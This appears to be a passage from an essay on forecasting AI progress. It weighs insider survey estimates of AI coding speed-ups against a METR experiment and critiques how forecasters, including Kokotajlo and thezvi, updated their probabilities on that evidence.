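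In August Kokotajlo again discounted what insiders reported. Anthropic's staff surveys put the coding speed-up at 4 times, but he used 2. After a correction for one unusually strong model, the surveys implied that the gain was doubling every three and a half months. He chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. A METR experiment had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. That result made a lower central estimate defensible, but giving a probability under 4% to what METR's figures implied three months later is much harder to defend, because it left so little room for the insiders to be right.

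thezvi also worries that some people have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Strong evidence usually produces underreaction in experiments, but a frightening report that everyone is discussing may be different. If the November revisions were too large, later evidence should tend to reverse them, though a single reversal would not establish that.

The averaging rule applies to thezvi as well. Suppose he was already 90% sure that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise his confidence only to 97%, a minor update, as he described. But on the same assumptions there was a 26% chance that METR would find no large acceleration, and that finding should have lowered his confidence to 69%. If he would have dismissed it because insiders were saying otherwise, he should not have counted the actual report as evidence for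 his view.
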